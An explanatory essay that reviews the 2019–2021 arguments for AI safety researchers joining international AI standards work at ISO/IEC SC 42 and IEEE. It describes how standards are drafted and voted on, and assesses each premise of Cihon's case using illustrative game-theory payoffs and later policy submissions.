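# The early case for AI safety engagement in international standards, and how it fared (2019–2026)

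## What international standards are and who makes them

An international standard is a document in which experts from many countries agree on a common way of making, testing or managing something. Standards specify the dimensions of shipping containers, the protocols for Wi-Fi and the steps a company takes to protect its data. Since 2016, some of the bodies that write them have been working on artificial intelligence. Between 2019 and 2021, a few researchers who worried about advanced AI argued that others who shared their worry should join that work. *Standards for AI Governance* (Cihon, 2019), for example, urged laboratories and AI researchers to take seats on the committees. The value of that advice depends partly on how the committees operate, and few AI researchers had any experience of them.

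### Standards and law

Cihon uses a definition from the political scientists Kenneth Abbott and Duncan Snidal, who call a standard "a guide for behavior and for judging behavior". The second half matters as much as the first, because customers, auditors and courts can measure conduct against a written standard. Product standards describe a thing, such as the dimensions of a freight container in ISO 668. Process standards describe how an organisation works, as ISO 9001 does for quality management and ISO/IEC 27001 does for information security.

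Standards come from private bodies rather than legislatures, and a firm that ignores one commits no offence. But a standard can later acquire legal force. Fort (2024), in *The Role of AI Safety Institutes in Contributing to International Standards*, notes that voluntary criteria become binding when policymakers cite them in regulation, and the European Union does this formally through its harmonised standards. Contracts have a similar effect. Cihon reports that project managers at the US Department of Defense can name a standard in a request for proposals, write it into the contract and then judge the supplier's work against it. Many firms also pay an outside auditor to certify that they follow a standard, usually because customers or regulators value the certificate.

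International standards also have a special legal status under the World Trade Organization's agreement on technical barriers to trade. A WTO committee has set six principles for deciding which documents qualify: transparency, openness, impartiality and consensus, effectiveness and relevance, coherence, and attention to developing countries. Much of the procedure described below exists to satisfy these principles. Openness is limited in practice, because ISO and IEC fund their work partly by selling their standards. Most of the texts are behind a paywall, whereas anyone can read a statute for free.

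### ISO, IEC and IEEE

The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) was founded in 1947. *Enhancing Trust Through Standards* (Sankaran, 2025) counts 169 member countries and more than 24,000 standards. ISO's members are national standards bodies, one per country, such as the British Standards Institution (BSI). The International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) has a similar structure and covers electrical and electronic technology. Both are private organisations that take up only the work their members propose and approve.

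In 1987 ISO and IEC formed a joint committee for information technology, JTC 1. By 2019 it had published about 3,000 standards, on subjects including programming languages, the JPEG image format and data security. JTC 1 divides its work among subcommittees, and in 2017 it created one for artificial intelligence, SC 42. SC 42 has working groups on foundational standards, data, trustworthiness, use cases and computational approaches, and it shares a group on governance with another subcommittee. The trustworthiness group is the closest to safety. In January 2019 it was drafting three technical reports, on the robustness of neural networks, bias and trustworthiness in general. Cihon described SC 42's projects at that point as few and preliminary.

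The Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers (IEEE) is a professional association of engineers, and its Standards Association is best known for Ethernet and Wi-Fi. In 2016 the Standards Association began a series of projects on ethics and autonomous systems, numbered from P7000 upwards. P7000 covers a process for handling ethical concerns during system design, P7001 is meant to define measurable levels of transparency, and P7003 deals with algorithmic bias. Cihon singled out P7009, on fail-safe design, because it was to include procedures for measuring, testing and certifying a system's ability to fail safely. The participants in this series are individuals, whereas ISO's are countries. Fort doubts that IEEE is truly international, because a disproportionate share of its participants come from the United States.

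A third body, the International Telecommunication Union, belongs to the United Nations and has run its own AI focus groups. Cihon set it aside as too narrow in scope. Fort adds that critics blame its loose procedures for low-quality or politically motivated proposals, and that some major US companies have left.

### From proposal to publication

The ISO/IEC Directives, Part 1, contain the rules for ISO and IEC work. This account follows the 21st edition (ISO/IEC, 2026), which replaces an older version and three separate supplements. In a May letter to its members, ISO (2026) said the new edition would take effect on 5 October 2026. SC 42 therefore wrote its earlier documents under older rules, which had the same main stages but some different thresholds and deadlines.

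Each country chooses its status in each committee. A participating member, or P-member, must vote and contribute to meetings. An observing member, or O-member, receives the documents and may comment and attend meetings. A P-member that misses a ballot gets a reminder, and if it gives no satisfactory answer within four weeks, it becomes an observer.

If BSI wanted an international standard for testing whether an AI system fails safely, it could first ask SC 42 to register a preliminary work item, an optional stage for subjects too immature for a deadline. ISO and IEC cancel any preliminary work item that has not become a formal proposal within 24 months.

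To make the formal proposal, BSI fills in a form justifying the work, nominates a project leader and attaches a first draft or at least an outline. Another committee, SC 42's own secretariat or an outside organisation with full liaison status could also make a proposal. The P-members then have twelve weeks to vote, or eight if the chair shortens the period. Two thirds of those voting must approve, and a vote against counts only if it comes with a reason. For the project to start, at least five of the P-members in favour must also commit experts to the drafting, or four if the committee has fewer than 17 P-members. An older, undated ISO guide gives the approval threshold as a simple majority, so the threshold has risen.

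Experts in a working group now write the working draft. P-members and some liaison organisations nominate these experts, who then act in a personal capacity, so an engineer nominated by BSI does not speak for BSI. The group works by consensus and revises the draft until its members are content with it. Outsiders can attend only as guests of the convenor, who runs the group, and for no more than two meetings. Somebody with a technical point probably has the best chance of changing the draft at this stage, while it is still short and no government or company has a settled position on it.

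The working draft becomes a committee draft when it goes to all the P-members and O-members of SC 42. From this stage on, individuals can respond only through their countries' national bodies. The national bodies have between eight and sixteen weeks to send comments, and ISO and IEC intend this as the main stage for national criticism. National bodies are supposed to settle their technical position early rather than surprise the committee with objections at the end. The chair can skip the stage if the working group already agrees and the quality of the document would not suffer.

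At the enquiry stage, the draft goes to every national body, including those with no seat in SC 42. Under ISO's guide, each body has three months to vote, and is meant to consult as wide a range of people in its country as it can and base its vote on what they say. To pass, a draft needs the support of at least two thirds of the committee's P-members, and no more than a quarter of all votes cast may be negative. An ISO bulletin of August 2026 states the second condition as approval by at least 75% of the member bodies casting a vote (ISO, 2026). A draft that fails goes back to the committee. One that passes normally returns to the national bodies as a final draft for a two-month yes-or-no vote on the same conditions, and ISO's central office then publishes it.

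Balloting and comment take nearly ten months, not counting drafting: twelve weeks for the proposal, eight for the committee draft, three months for the enquiry and two for the final vote. A project that has not reached the final vote within 36 months now faces automatic cancellation, with one possible extension of up to a year.

Fort says published standards are typically revised every five years, though a committee may start a revision at any time. From May 2027, ISO plans to replace its systematic reviews with "stability dates". According to the English text in JISC/JSA (2026), the committee must receive a recommendation to confirm, revise, amend or withdraw a document before its stability date, and the review should cover whether the document has become outdated. Because AI changes quickly, a committee's willingness to revise a standard early may matter more than the formal interval.

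### Consensus without unanimity

ISO and IEC require consensus for a standard. They say that consensus requires "the resolution of substantial objections", which is a weaker demand than unanimity. Cihon observes that committees often reach it through small wording changes that let an objector accept the text. A refusal of support does not always count as sustained opposition under the rules. For example, a liaison organisation may decline to endorse a draft without blocking it.

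A draft can meet the voting thresholds despite considerable opposition. If 60 countries vote and 30 of them are P-members of the committee, the draft needs at least 20 yes votes from the P-members and no more than 15 noes overall. It could therefore become an International Standard with ten of the most involved countries and five others against it. Each country has one vote whatever its size, so neither the United States nor China can veto a standard alone or pass one without many allies.

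These rules govern agreement on a standard's text. A yes vote does not commit a country or its companies to using the standard.

### Ways in for an outsider

An individual cannot join ISO. The help pages in ISO's *Standards development* refer newcomers to their national standards body. The usual first step is to join that body's mirror committee, which follows SC 42, comments on its drafts and decides the country's vote. In Britain this is BSI's committee ART/1, and in the United States it is the AI committee of INCITS, the InterNational Committee for Information Technology Standards. When Cihon wrote, any US national with a material interest in the work could join the American committee for an annual fee of several hundred to several thousand dollars.

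Being useful on a mirror committee also improves a person's chance of joining a working group that drafts standards, because national bodies nominate most of the experts. A convenor can report an inactive expert, and if the national body does not respond satisfactorily, the expert loses the place and cannot return to that group for a year.

Organisations have the further option of liaison status, which brings no vote. It has three categories:

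- Category A works at the level of the whole committee. Its holders may propose new standards, comment on drafts and nominate experts, who can go on to lead a project. The organisation must be a not-for-profit legal entity with members worldwide or across a broad region.
- Category B is for intergovernmental organisations that want to follow the work. They can comment but cannot propose standards.
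- Category C covers a single working group. Its representatives take a full part in the drafting but cannot lead it or propose new work.

The central office first consults the standards body of the country where the applicant has its headquarters, and then two thirds of the P-members voting must approve any of these liaisons. Under these criteria, a company that sells AI models cannot become a liaison, and a university institute without members could not obtain category A. Both would have to go through a national body or an association. Cihon suggested the Partnership on AI, a forum that leading AI firms founded, as a candidate.

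Large companies have used more forceful methods. When Microsoft wanted its Open XML document format to become an ISO standard, it placed experts on several national committees at once, and those committees then influenced the discussion at ISO. Open XML, like Adobe's PDF, was already a finished specification when ISO took it up. JTC 1 has long allowed recognised organisations to submit completed texts for a vote among the national bodies, and more than a hundred standards had been adopted this way by 2019.

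Joining IEEE's work is much easier. For most of the P7000 series, a person only had to contact a working group and express interest. The exception was a related programme to certify AI systems for transparency, accountability and algorithmic bias, which IEEE restricted to people from organisations with an advanced corporate membership.

### The authors and their worries

Cihon wrote as a research affiliate of the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), then part of the Future of Humanity Institute at the University of Oxford. The institute studied humanity's long-term prospects and the dangers that could end them. GovAI left Oxford in 2021 to become an independent non-profit, and the university closed the institute in April 2024. The other institution with authors in the early debate is the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a policy research group that Georgetown University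 in Washington founded in January 2019.

In 2019 these people feared competition without common rules. Governments were publishing national AI strategies full of incentives for research, and Cihon thought that countries competing to attract the industry might neglect oversight or even weaken it. He thought the possible harms ranged from biased systems to threats to human existence. Laboratories trying to build advanced AI already worked in many countries and differed widely in their safety procedures, and he cited survey evidence that AI researchers expected machines to match people at many tasks within the decade. He conceded in a footnote that scholars seldom observe a "race to the bottom" in regulation, because laws and corporate investments change slowly, but he judged that the stakes in AI made such inertia less likely. He thought a dedicated agency, like those for nuclear energy and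 civil aviation, might well have suited the task, but none existed, and SC 42 and IEEE were already drafting standards.

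## The argument of the Future of Humanity Institute's 2019 report

Cihon never sets out his case for joining the standards committees as a numbered argument, but it comes down to six premises and a conclusion:

1. AI development needs coordination across borders, because national rules alone may leave gaps or set off a competition to regulate less.
2. International standards can contain useful safety requirements, both for AI systems and for the way laboratories work.
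3. Governments, trade bodies and large companies already have ways to spread and enforce such standards around the world.
4. States and laboratories that share standards will find it easier to trust one another.
5. Technical experts who join the process can change what the standards require.
6. Experts who join early will achieve more than experts who join late.
7. Therefore, the AI research community should take part in international standards work.

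Premises 2 and 3 together give a route to safer AI, in which somebody writes a safety requirement into a standard and governments and customers then get laboratories to follow it. Premise 4 adds a separate benefit, which could be real even if the standards were mediocre. Premises 5 and 6 are reasons for AI researchers in particular to do the work, and to start soon. A failure at one point can undo success at another. For example, researchers could win every dispute on a committee and still achieve little if laboratories then ignored the standard.

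Cihon lists one more benefit, which some of his readers might have seen as a drawback. Standards make markets more efficient by lowering trade barriers and sparing firms duplicated effort, and he expected this to bring more money into AI research. Faster progress could lead laboratories to race harder and take fewer precautions. He replied that standards work would speed up the industry whether or not safety-minded people took part, so they needed to take part to get the safety provisions as well. That seems right if premises 2 to 4 hold. If those premises fail, safety researchers will have spent their time mostly speeding up AI development.

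### Why national rules might not be enough

The fear of a regulatory race depends on how easily AI companies can move. Cihon points out that a government can start to worry about losing a company before the company relocates or even threatens to. He expects many AI rules to reflect local conditions and doesn't claim that all of them must be global.

In *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development*, published a few months later, OpenAI researchers Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019) described a similar problem among companies. They begin by noting that safety work takes time and money. Buyers have trouble judging how safe a complex model is, and some of the harm may fall on people who never bought it. A company that cuts its safety work may therefore get ahead, which gives its rivals a reason to cut theirs.

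Askell and colleagues then ask why drug companies, for whom speed also matters, don't do the same. They answer that regulation, liability and customers make firms in older industries pay for their own safety failures. If so, a single country with strict liability law could do a good deal by itself to improve safety. The case for *international* coordination also depends on companies being able to escape that law by moving, and Askell and colleagues think private AI companies can generally relocate easily.

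Askell and colleagues are less sure that being first is worth much. Companies that enter a market late can copy the leader's research and wait until the regulations are clear, and some economists think these advantages often outweigh those of going first. If so, AI companies have less reason to race. Askell and colleagues present their paper as an analysis of the more pessimistic scenarios, and premise 1 needs the same qualification.

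### What a safety standard could contain

Cihon wanted standards that would make AI systems more secure, robust and explainable, reduce their bias and ensure that they fail safely. He expected such standards to work partly by redirecting research funding. If customers and regulators insist on explainable systems, for example, funders have less reason to support research on opaque ones. He also wanted standards for the research process and sketched two prototypes, one for safety procedures in research and one for measuring what a system can do.

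Cihon's best precedent is functional safety, the practice of identifying what could go wrong when a system operates and reducing each risk to a tolerable level. Engineers have a generic standard for this, IEC 61508, from which standards for road vehicles and nuclear power plant control systems descend. An employee of a company developing self-driving technology told Cihon that every team there had a safety strategy citing the standard. But these standards apply to engineering a product with a known purpose. Cihon says that standards for fundamental research have no precedent, so premise 2 is much better supported for finished systems than for the experiments that lead to them.

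### Network and enforced standards

Cihon uses a two-by-two typology to examine who would follow a safety standard and why. One axis is the familiar division between product and process standards. The other, taken from Abbott and Snidal's *International "Standards" and International Governance* (2000), concerns the incentives of the people who might adopt the standard.

Cihon distinguishes network standards from enforced standards. A network standard becomes more useful to each user as others adopt it, just as a phone is more useful when it can call other models as well as its own. An institution may have to get everyone to settle on the same standard, but afterwards nobody gains by leaving. An enforced standard limits harm to third parties. A factory owner who follows a pollution standard bears the cost while the neighbours get the benefit, so the owner is tempted to ignore the standard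 unless somebody rewards compliance or punishes violations.

| | Product | Process |
|---|---|---|
| Network | Wi-Fi connection protocols (IEEE 802.11) | Software life cycle management (ISO/IEC/IEEE 12207) |
| Enforced | Sustainably sourced paper (Forest Stewardship Council) | Functional safety management for road vehicles (ISO 26262) |

Both states and private bodies can enforce standards. Third-party auditors certify paper, for example, whereas carmakers need ISO 26262 to satisfy safety regulations and import rules. A firm can also certify itself, but it risks punishment if a regulator later finds that it lied.

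Cihon sorted the AI standards projects under way in January 2019 into the same four cells. Of the 17 he lists, eight are network-product standards, four are network-process, two are enforced-product and three are enforced-process. The enforced-process standards deal with student data, employee data and the ethics of nudging people, and none concerns the safety of AI research. Only two of the 17 come from SC 42, which he considered the more important venue. Both are network-product standards, one on terminology and one on a framework for describing machine learning systems.

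Cihon may have put some projects in the wrong cell of his grid. He classes IEEE's draft on algorithmic bias as a network standard, which implies that companies would adopt it for their own benefit. For *Can we standardise the frontier of AI?* (2025), Roberts and Ziosi interviewed 50 experts on AI standards, with fairness in large language models as their case study. They treat standards that make AI safer or more ethical as attempts to limit harm to others, and say these typically need regulatory, reputational or commercial incentives. If they are right, more of the 2019 projects needed enforcement than Cihon's grid implies.

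### Two laboratories and a costly safety process

Cihon says that enforced standards can resemble a Prisoner's Dilemma, a game in which each player does better by defecting, although both would prefer that neither did. He gives no numbers, so the payoffs below are invented for illustration.

Suppose two laboratories, A and B, are each deciding whether to adopt a costly safety process. The first number in each cell is A's payoff and the second is B's.

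| | B adopts | B does not adopt |
|---|---|---|
| A adopts | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| A does not adopt | 4, 1 | 2, 2 |

If B adopts, A gets 3 by adopting and 4 by cutting corners. If B doesn't adopt, A gets 1 by adopting and 2 by cutting corners. So A should cut corners whatever B does. B faces the same choice, so both cut corners and get 2, when they could have had 3 if both had adopted.

Now suppose that somebody offers a benefit worth *b*, such as a government contract or a lower insurance premium, to every laboratory that adopts the process and to no others. If its rival adopts, a laboratory gets 3 + *b* by adopting and 4 by cutting corners. If its rival doesn't, it gets 1 + *b* by adopting and 2 by cutting corners. Adopting is better in both cases if *b* is greater than 1. If *b* is 1.5, for instance, adopting yields 4.5 rather than 4, or 2.5 rather than 2, so both laboratories adopt.

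Cihon says that the benefits must be "excludible", meaning that firms that don't follow the standard cannot get them. If a laboratory can skip the safety process, falsely claim to have followed it, and still collect the benefit half the time, honest adoption brings an advantage of only 0.75 when *b* is 1.5, and the laboratory again does better by cutting corners. The benefit would have to exceed 2 to restore the incentive to follow the standard. This is why audits matter so much for enforced standards, and why Cihon worried that IEEE's planned ethics certificates might have no external verification.

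The *b* needed also depends on how much a laboratory could win by being the only one to cut corners. If it could win a commanding lead worth 10, *b* would have to exceed 7 before adoption was the better choice against a careful rival. A certificate that customers like might be enough in an ordinary market, but probably not in a race that companies thought they could win outright.

A network standard creates different incentives. Suppose the two laboratories are choosing a shared data format, and each gets 3 if both adopt it, 2 if neither does, and 1 if only one does, because their systems then don't work together. Once both have adopted the format, a laboratory that drops it falls from 3 to 1, so nobody has to enforce it. But a laboratory that adopts it alone falls from 2 to 1, so they may need a committee to help them switch together.

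### Research without buyers

Most of the rewards for following a standard come from customers, though insurers may also charge a certified firm less. Cihon concluded that these incentives weaken as the subject of the standard gets further from an ordinary market transaction. A laboratory doing basic research may have nobody to reward it for being certified, so in the game its *b* could be close to zero. He therefore thought that a safety standard for basic research was unlikely to develop without concerted effort from the AI community.

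The commercial success of large language models has changed this somewhat. Laboratories that once published papers now sell access to their models, and customers could in principle ask how those models were trained and tested. Roberts and Ziosi argue that this pressure may be weak because general-purpose models have customers in every sector, whereas in some industries a few dominant buyers can force their suppliers to get certified. They add that a model may change soon after an auditor certifies it, which could quickly make the certificate worthless. Their interviewees thought that certifying the organisation might be more sensible. Even then, a customer has little reason to care about an experiment that never becomes a product.

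### Existing ways to spread a standard

The third premise is that no new enforcement system is needed, because some voluntary standards are already enforced through trade rules, regulations and government contracts. Multinational companies can also require their suppliers to follow standards, and following a standard can protect a company in a lawsuit.

Cihon adds that these pressures can reinforce one another. If a large country makes a standard compulsory, a multinational may find it cheaper to follow the standard everywhere than to run different procedures in each country. It then has a reason to lobby other governments for the same rule, so that its local competitors bear the same costs. He cites the chemical company DuPont, which lobbied for a global agreement to ban ozone-depleting chemicals after it faced US environmental regulation.

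For the same reason, he ranked SC 42 above IEEE as a place for long-term work, although IEEE's AI projects were further along. Government regulations already required various ISO standards, and he could find none that required an IEEE standard. States also have more influence in ISO and IEC, and in the past their involvement had made enforced standards more effective.

He admits that using these mechanisms for AI would not be easy. The DuPont case also began with a government that was willing to regulate a major industry. It suggests that companies may help export a rule they already have to obey, but it is weak evidence about a voluntary standard that no large country has made compulsory.

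### Trust among rivals

Cihon begins his argument for the trust premise with the standards body, where people with opposing views can meet and agree on a text. A modest agreement on definitions or measurements may then lead to a more demanding one. His example is the Vienna Convention on the ozone layer, which provided the framework for the Montreal Protocol. The example is imperfect because DuPont's lobbying suggests that commercial interest played some part in the Montreal Protocol, and it is hard to say how much trust contributed.

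He also thought standards could let laboratories choose what to disclose. A laboratory that published everything about its most advanced systems, or even reported what they could do, might create new dangers. By publicly committing to a known standard, it could tell outsiders something about its practices without giving away the technology. In its summary of the report, the Future of Humanity Institute describes this as a way for laboratories to share information about threats and remedies while avoiding incentives to race.

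The game suggests that trust alone won't always be enough. With the original payoffs, a laboratory that is certain its rival will adopt the safety process still does best by cutting corners, which pays 4. Trust becomes decisive if cutting corners while the rival adopts pays less, say 2.5. A laboratory then does better to adopt if its rival adopts (3 against 2.5), but not if its rival doesn't (1 against 2). If it thinks its rival will adopt with probability *p*, adopting has an expected payoff of 1 + 2*p* and cutting corners has 2 + 0.5*p*, so adopting is better when *p* is above two thirds. A standard that raised the laboratory's confidence in its rival from 50% to 80% would therefore change its decision without any reward or penalty.

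Askell and colleagues list five conditions that favour cooperation. One is high trust, and the other four correspond roughly to the payoffs: joint adoption is very valuable, joint failure is very bad, a lone adopter loses little and a lone defector gains little. Repeated dealings also help, because a company that cheats may suffer for it later. The researchers warn that very rapid progress could make AI development more like a game that companies play only once, in which case trust would be least useful when the stakes were highest.

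### What experts could contribute

ISO and IEC generally expect people who want to change a draft to give technical reasons, which Cihon thought gave individual researchers unusual leverage. A UN group of governmental experts produces only advice, and legislators can disregard a witness's testimony. A researcher on a drafting group, by contrast, helps write text that companies and governments may later use. She can also keep her research job, which she would have to give up to work for a regulator.

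Cihon acknowledged that technical reasoning usually leaves several defensible versions of a standard, each better for some companies than for others. Influencing the choice requires technical expertise, money, timely information about the committees' work, and knowledge of how the institutions operate. He judged that the AI research community had the expertise and money but lacked the rest. He expected the committees to become more politicised, as telecommunications bodies had by the time of 5G, and wanted researchers to get involved before that happened.

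### The four recommendations

Cihon first advises leading laboratories to build the capacity to understand standards and help make them, either with their own staff or through a partner organisation. Large firms might already have people who work on product standards, and he suggests connecting them with the research teams. Laboratories that want to learn before committing could join OCEANIS, a discussion forum that IEEE, IEC and other standards bodies founded.

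The second recommendation is that AI researchers join ongoing projects at SC 42 and IEEE, and that associations such as the Partnership on AI apply to become liaisons. It might be better to develop some standards elsewhere and bring them to an international body later.

Third, he calls for more research on what safety standards should require and how to get them adopted. He proposes that each important standard have a plan identifying the likely first adopters, the best policy mechanisms for spreading it and the help that AI researchers could give. He concedes that scholars had done little work on how individual firms influence international standards, or on how standards spread in practice. Premises 3 and 5 depend on the answers to these questions, so he was asking people to act on fairly thin evidence.

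The last recommendation is to use standards to change the culture of AI development. A laboratory that adopts a standard accepts that outsiders have a stake in its procedures, and its researchers may come to treat the required steps as routine. Cihon imagines software that prompts researchers to consider safety risks and remedies before they can train a model. Repetition can also lead researchers to complete such steps without thinking about them, and nothing in the proposal rules that out.

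The report argued that researchers should try to influence AI standards only on subjects that matter for advanced AI and that companies might neglect if left to themselves. Standards for self-driving cars fail the second condition, because no manufacturer or government wants to endanger its customers or citizens.

### Limits that Cihon stated, and one he left open

Cihon says that standards "will not be a complete solution". His main example of firms accepting real costs to limit harm to others was ISO 14001, the environmental management standard, and he acknowledges that it has not solved the larger environmental problems. Its notable success was among middle-tier firms that did not otherwise compete on their environmental record. If AI standards work the same way, they may do more for laboratories with poor safety practices than for the leading ones. That would be useful, but it is different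 from making the most advanced systems safe.

He also says that market forces are too weak to produce standards for fundamental research. In July 2019 he restated his case in an article for United Nations University's *AI & Global Governance* series and added further warnings. Malicious actors could ignore a voluntary standard. Businesses prioritize standards that help them buy and sell, so safety standards for other parts of AI development might come slowly or not at all. Trade disputes, such as the one over the Chinese telecommunications company Huawei, could make the committees harder to work with.

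Cihon also believes that expert participation lends legitimacy to the finished standard. He counts this as an advantage because governments and companies will more readily adopt a document that respected experts helped to write. But expert participation would help a weak standard just as much, and a laboratory that met it could point to the safety researchers on the committee as evidence that it had done enough.

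Even if all six premises are true, researchers should join the committees only if they would do less good with the same hours elsewhere. O'Keefe, Leung and Anderljung, who later renewed Cihon's call, note that setting standards is slow and expensive, and say that AI safety researchers should not reallocate their time lightly. They also warn that industry employees are heavily represented in standards bodies, which increases the risk that companies will capture the process. The weakest point in the case for individual engagement is probably how much a typical researcher could expect to achieve against industry employees.

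### What would count for or against each premise by 2026

Roberts and Ziosi found very little public data on who proposes and drafts standards, and no public dataset showing who adopts them. Much of the evidence for testing the premises therefore has to come from interviews, company announcements and the standards themselves. The tests below are numbered to match the premises.

1. Evidence that governments weakened safety rules to attract AI companies, or that laboratories cut safety work because of foreign rivals, would support the need for coordination. Several countries adopting strict rules independently, without losing their AI companies, would count against it. A new national AI strategy is weak evidence either way, since a government can promote an industry and regulate it at the same time.

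2. The published texts can settle most of the question about content. A standard supports the premise if it contains a safety requirement that applies to frontier AI, that an auditor could check and that a careless laboratory would fail. Definitions and general advice on managing risk are much weaker support, because a laboratory could follow them without changing anything that affects safety. Requirements for finished products would leave Cihon's hopes for research standards unproven.

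3. To show that existing institutions spread safety practice, it would help to find laws, contracts or customers that require an AI standard. Better evidence would be a laboratory that changed its procedures to comply. A certificate proves less, since the laboratory may have been doing everything already. Low adoption despite several years of availability would count against the premise, and the interviewees of Roberts and Ziosi reported low adoption in 2025. But if governments only recently made a standard compulsory, or have yet to do so, the test of that mechanism is incomplete.

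4. Trust should show up as reliance. A state might accept another country's test results, or a laboratory might share information about dangerous incidents because a common standard protects it. A later agreement that builds on a standard would also count. Fort judges process and management standards best suited to building trust between China and a group of countries that includes the United States, and gives incident response plans as an example, so that is a reasonable place to look. Votes for the same text are poor evidence, because they commit nobody to using it. If states kept agreeing on standards and still refused to rely on one another's compliance, the premise would be in trouble.

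5. The claim that experts can shape standards requires evidence of participation and then of influence. Committee lists can show that safety researchers took part. Influence requires a change in the text that somebody can trace to their drafts or comments and that would probably not have happened without them. Participants' own accounts are useful but may be generous. If researchers took part for years and changed nothing important, that would count heavily against the premise. If they mostly stayed away, it remains largely untested, because their absence doesn't show what they could have done.

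6. Early engagement paid off if choices made in the first few years survived into later standards, or if people who arrived later found that they could no longer change them. It did not pay off if the technology made the early work obsolete. Roberts and Ziosi report that many existing fairness standards were written with narrow classification systems in mind and may not suit language models, which suggests that some early effort went into the wrong problem. Newcomers who easily secured major changes after 2023 would be further evidence that researchers could have waited.

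## Other arguments for standards work, 2019 to 2021

In May 2019 the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the US government's principal agency for standards, asked for advice on how federal agencies should engage with AI standards. Several groups that worried about advanced AI replied, including the Center for Human Compatible AI at Berkeley. Over the next two years, other authors published arguments for standards work. They mostly agreed with Cihon that markets alone would not produce enough safety, but disagreed about whether to include China and how soon anyone could write a useful safety standard.

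### Research before standards

CSET (2019) told NIST that standards are "a prerequisite" for coordination on trustworthy AI, within and between countries. It called a system trustworthy if people could rely on it to work in every setting it was meant for. There were no common metrics for this, so people might agree that the AI in a self-driving car should be interpretable but mean different things by it. CSET expected developers who lacked a clear picture of the risks to take either too little care or too much. It also thought adversaries might fail to find common ground on how to develop and use the technology.

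This claim is stronger than Cihon's. He thought shared standards would make trust easier, whereas CSET thought uniform industry practice, regulation and treaties all depended on them. CSET's claim is probably too strong, since the OECD, an economic organisation of mostly rich democracies, adopted AI principles that same month without any agreed way to measure trustworthiness. The claim is more plausible for agreements that somebody has to verify, because an inspector needs something to measure.

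CSET described safety standards as the last step in a long process, and did not want committees to start writing them straight away. Researchers would first list the uses of AI, then work out how a system might fail in each use and how much harm would follow, and eventually develop metrics and benchmarks. So CSET's main request was for a National AI Testbed, an online platform with datasets, code and test environments. Government data would attract researchers to the platform, and vetted outsiders could use it to examine models that were too risky to publish. CSET's example was GPT-2, a language model that OpenAI had recently declined to release in full for fear of misuse. CSET admitted that it was unclear which areas were ready for standards.

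When NIST circulated a draft plan, CSET (2019) replied in July with much the same advice and asked for more emphasis on international standards bodies. It argued that American leadership in those bodies would reduce global risk and help US companies in foreign markets. It wanted federal agencies to focus on subjects that companies were likely to neglect, especially safety. Industry's early efforts, such as the MLPerf benchmarks, had mostly dealt with matters like interoperability and training performance.

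NIST's draft also warned that premature standards might stifle innovation. CSET responded by favouring performance-based standards, which specify a result and leave the method open. For example, a hypothetical rule that a car's vision system must detect 99.9% of pedestrians in fog would still apply if the algorithm changed, while a rule about how to train the system might not. But a performance-based standard needs a reliable test of performance, and CSET had just told NIST that the foundations for safety standards were far from complete. Its proposal therefore works only once the research has succeeded. This weakens the case for writing safety standards early, although researchers might still want to join a committee early to stop it from writing bad ones.

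### Specific proposals for safety standards

The Center for the Governance of AI, Future of Life Institute and Center for Long-Term Cybersecurity (2019) sent NIST a joint reply in June, with contributions from two researchers at the University of Cambridge. They repeated Cihon's point that markets do little for standards in basic research and warned that the demand NIST could observe would therefore understate the need.

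They then gave NIST some fairly specific ideas. One was a checklist for researchers to complete before implementing a system, recording a precise specification, the steps taken to make the system robust and the methods of assurance. Another was a certificate for models trained to withstand adversarial inputs, which are data designed to fool a model. They also suggested that designers declare, in a machine-readable format, which side effects they had considered and what they had done about them.

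An auditor could, in principle, check all of these. But a completed checklist may show only that someone filled it in, and a declaration about side effects omits any that the designers didn't foresee. The certificate is more demanding because the groups wanted it backed by specialised tests that could guarantee some degree of robustness.

The groups asked the government to put international standards ahead of national ones. They also suggested that the United States consider using the World Trade Organization's dispute system against countries that broke the agreement on technical barriers to trade. But US policy lets federal agencies reject an international standard as "impractical", for instance because it is inadequate or ineffectual, and the groups said that in such cases the country should be willing to develop additional standards for safe and ethical AI. So even these supporters of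 international standards thought that the committees might agree on something too weak to use.

In July the Center for the Governance of AI (2019) and its partners proposed line edits to NIST's draft. They asked NIST to delete a sentence that let system owners decide which risks to accept, because it left out the effects on everyone else. They also asked for a new line stating that standards should help AI systems function safely and securely throughout their life cycles.

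### A coalition of democracies

In *Agile Alliances*, a CSET report, Imbrie, Fedasiuk and colleagues (2020) asked how the United States and its allies could use AI to promote liberal democratic values. They worried that China and Russia were exporting surveillance and censorship technology, and recommended ten initiatives in response. Most concern other matters, such as export controls on chip-making supply chains, data sharing and joint research, but the ninth is to shape global norms and standards for AI.

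Imbrie and colleagues wanted the United States to lead its allies in setting international rules of conduct, building on the OECD principles and ISO's work. The allies could set up a standing platform to coordinate their policies on standard-setting in international bodies such as SC 42. In the longer term, they might create a common AI market, with shared standards for testing AI systems and shared practices for certifying companies that support democratic values and privacy. Countries outside the group would then have a commercial reason to follow the same rules.

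Access to that market would be what Cihon called an excludible benefit, because companies that ignored the rules could not get it. It might influence a Chinese company that hoped to sell in Europe, but would have much less influence on a laboratory that worked for its own government or sold only at home.

The sixth initiative also involves standards, but for armed forces. Allies that fight together need compatible systems, so Imbrie and colleagues proposed common standards for the interpretability, safety and security of military AI. They suggested working through NATO and similar defence arrangements rather than ISO. The allies would measure accuracy with the same training and test data and agree on how robust a system must be for a given operation. These standards should need less enforcement than most safety standards, since an army that ignored them would find it harder to work with its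 allies.

To find out what allies wanted, Imbrie and colleagues surveyed officials in October and November 2019. They contacted 60 people from 27 countries and the European Union, and 15 replied, representing 11 countries and the EU. All 15 were extremely or very interested in coordinating policy on AI norms and standards, and there was less agreement on every other initiative. Twelve said their countries considered the United States a reliable partner on AI. The other three, representing France, Germany and the EU, had concerns about its reliability.

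The unanimity is weaker evidence than it sounds, because the sample was small and not random, and officials could express interest without committing to anything. The respondents also came from foreign ministries, embassies and science agencies, whereas national standards bodies cast the votes at ISO. Imbrie and Fedasiuk's one-page summary for policymakers, *Collaborating with allies to shape the trajectory of artificial intelligence*, describes a survey of "more than a dozen" allies and partners, which fits the number of countries they contacted but not the number that answered.

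Imbrie and colleagues name six countries as the best partners for work on standards: Canada, the United Kingdom, Ireland, Australia, Singapore and Japan. Nobody from Canada, Ireland or Singapore answered the survey. They chose the six partly by the number of diplomatic posts and AI policy documents, and by how often words such as "standards" appear in national AI strategies. They also treated willingness to ban Huawei's products as a sign of willingness to work with the United States, although only Australia and Japan among the six had banned them. None of these measures shows how many experts a country sends to standards committees or how much influence those experts have, which seems more relevant.

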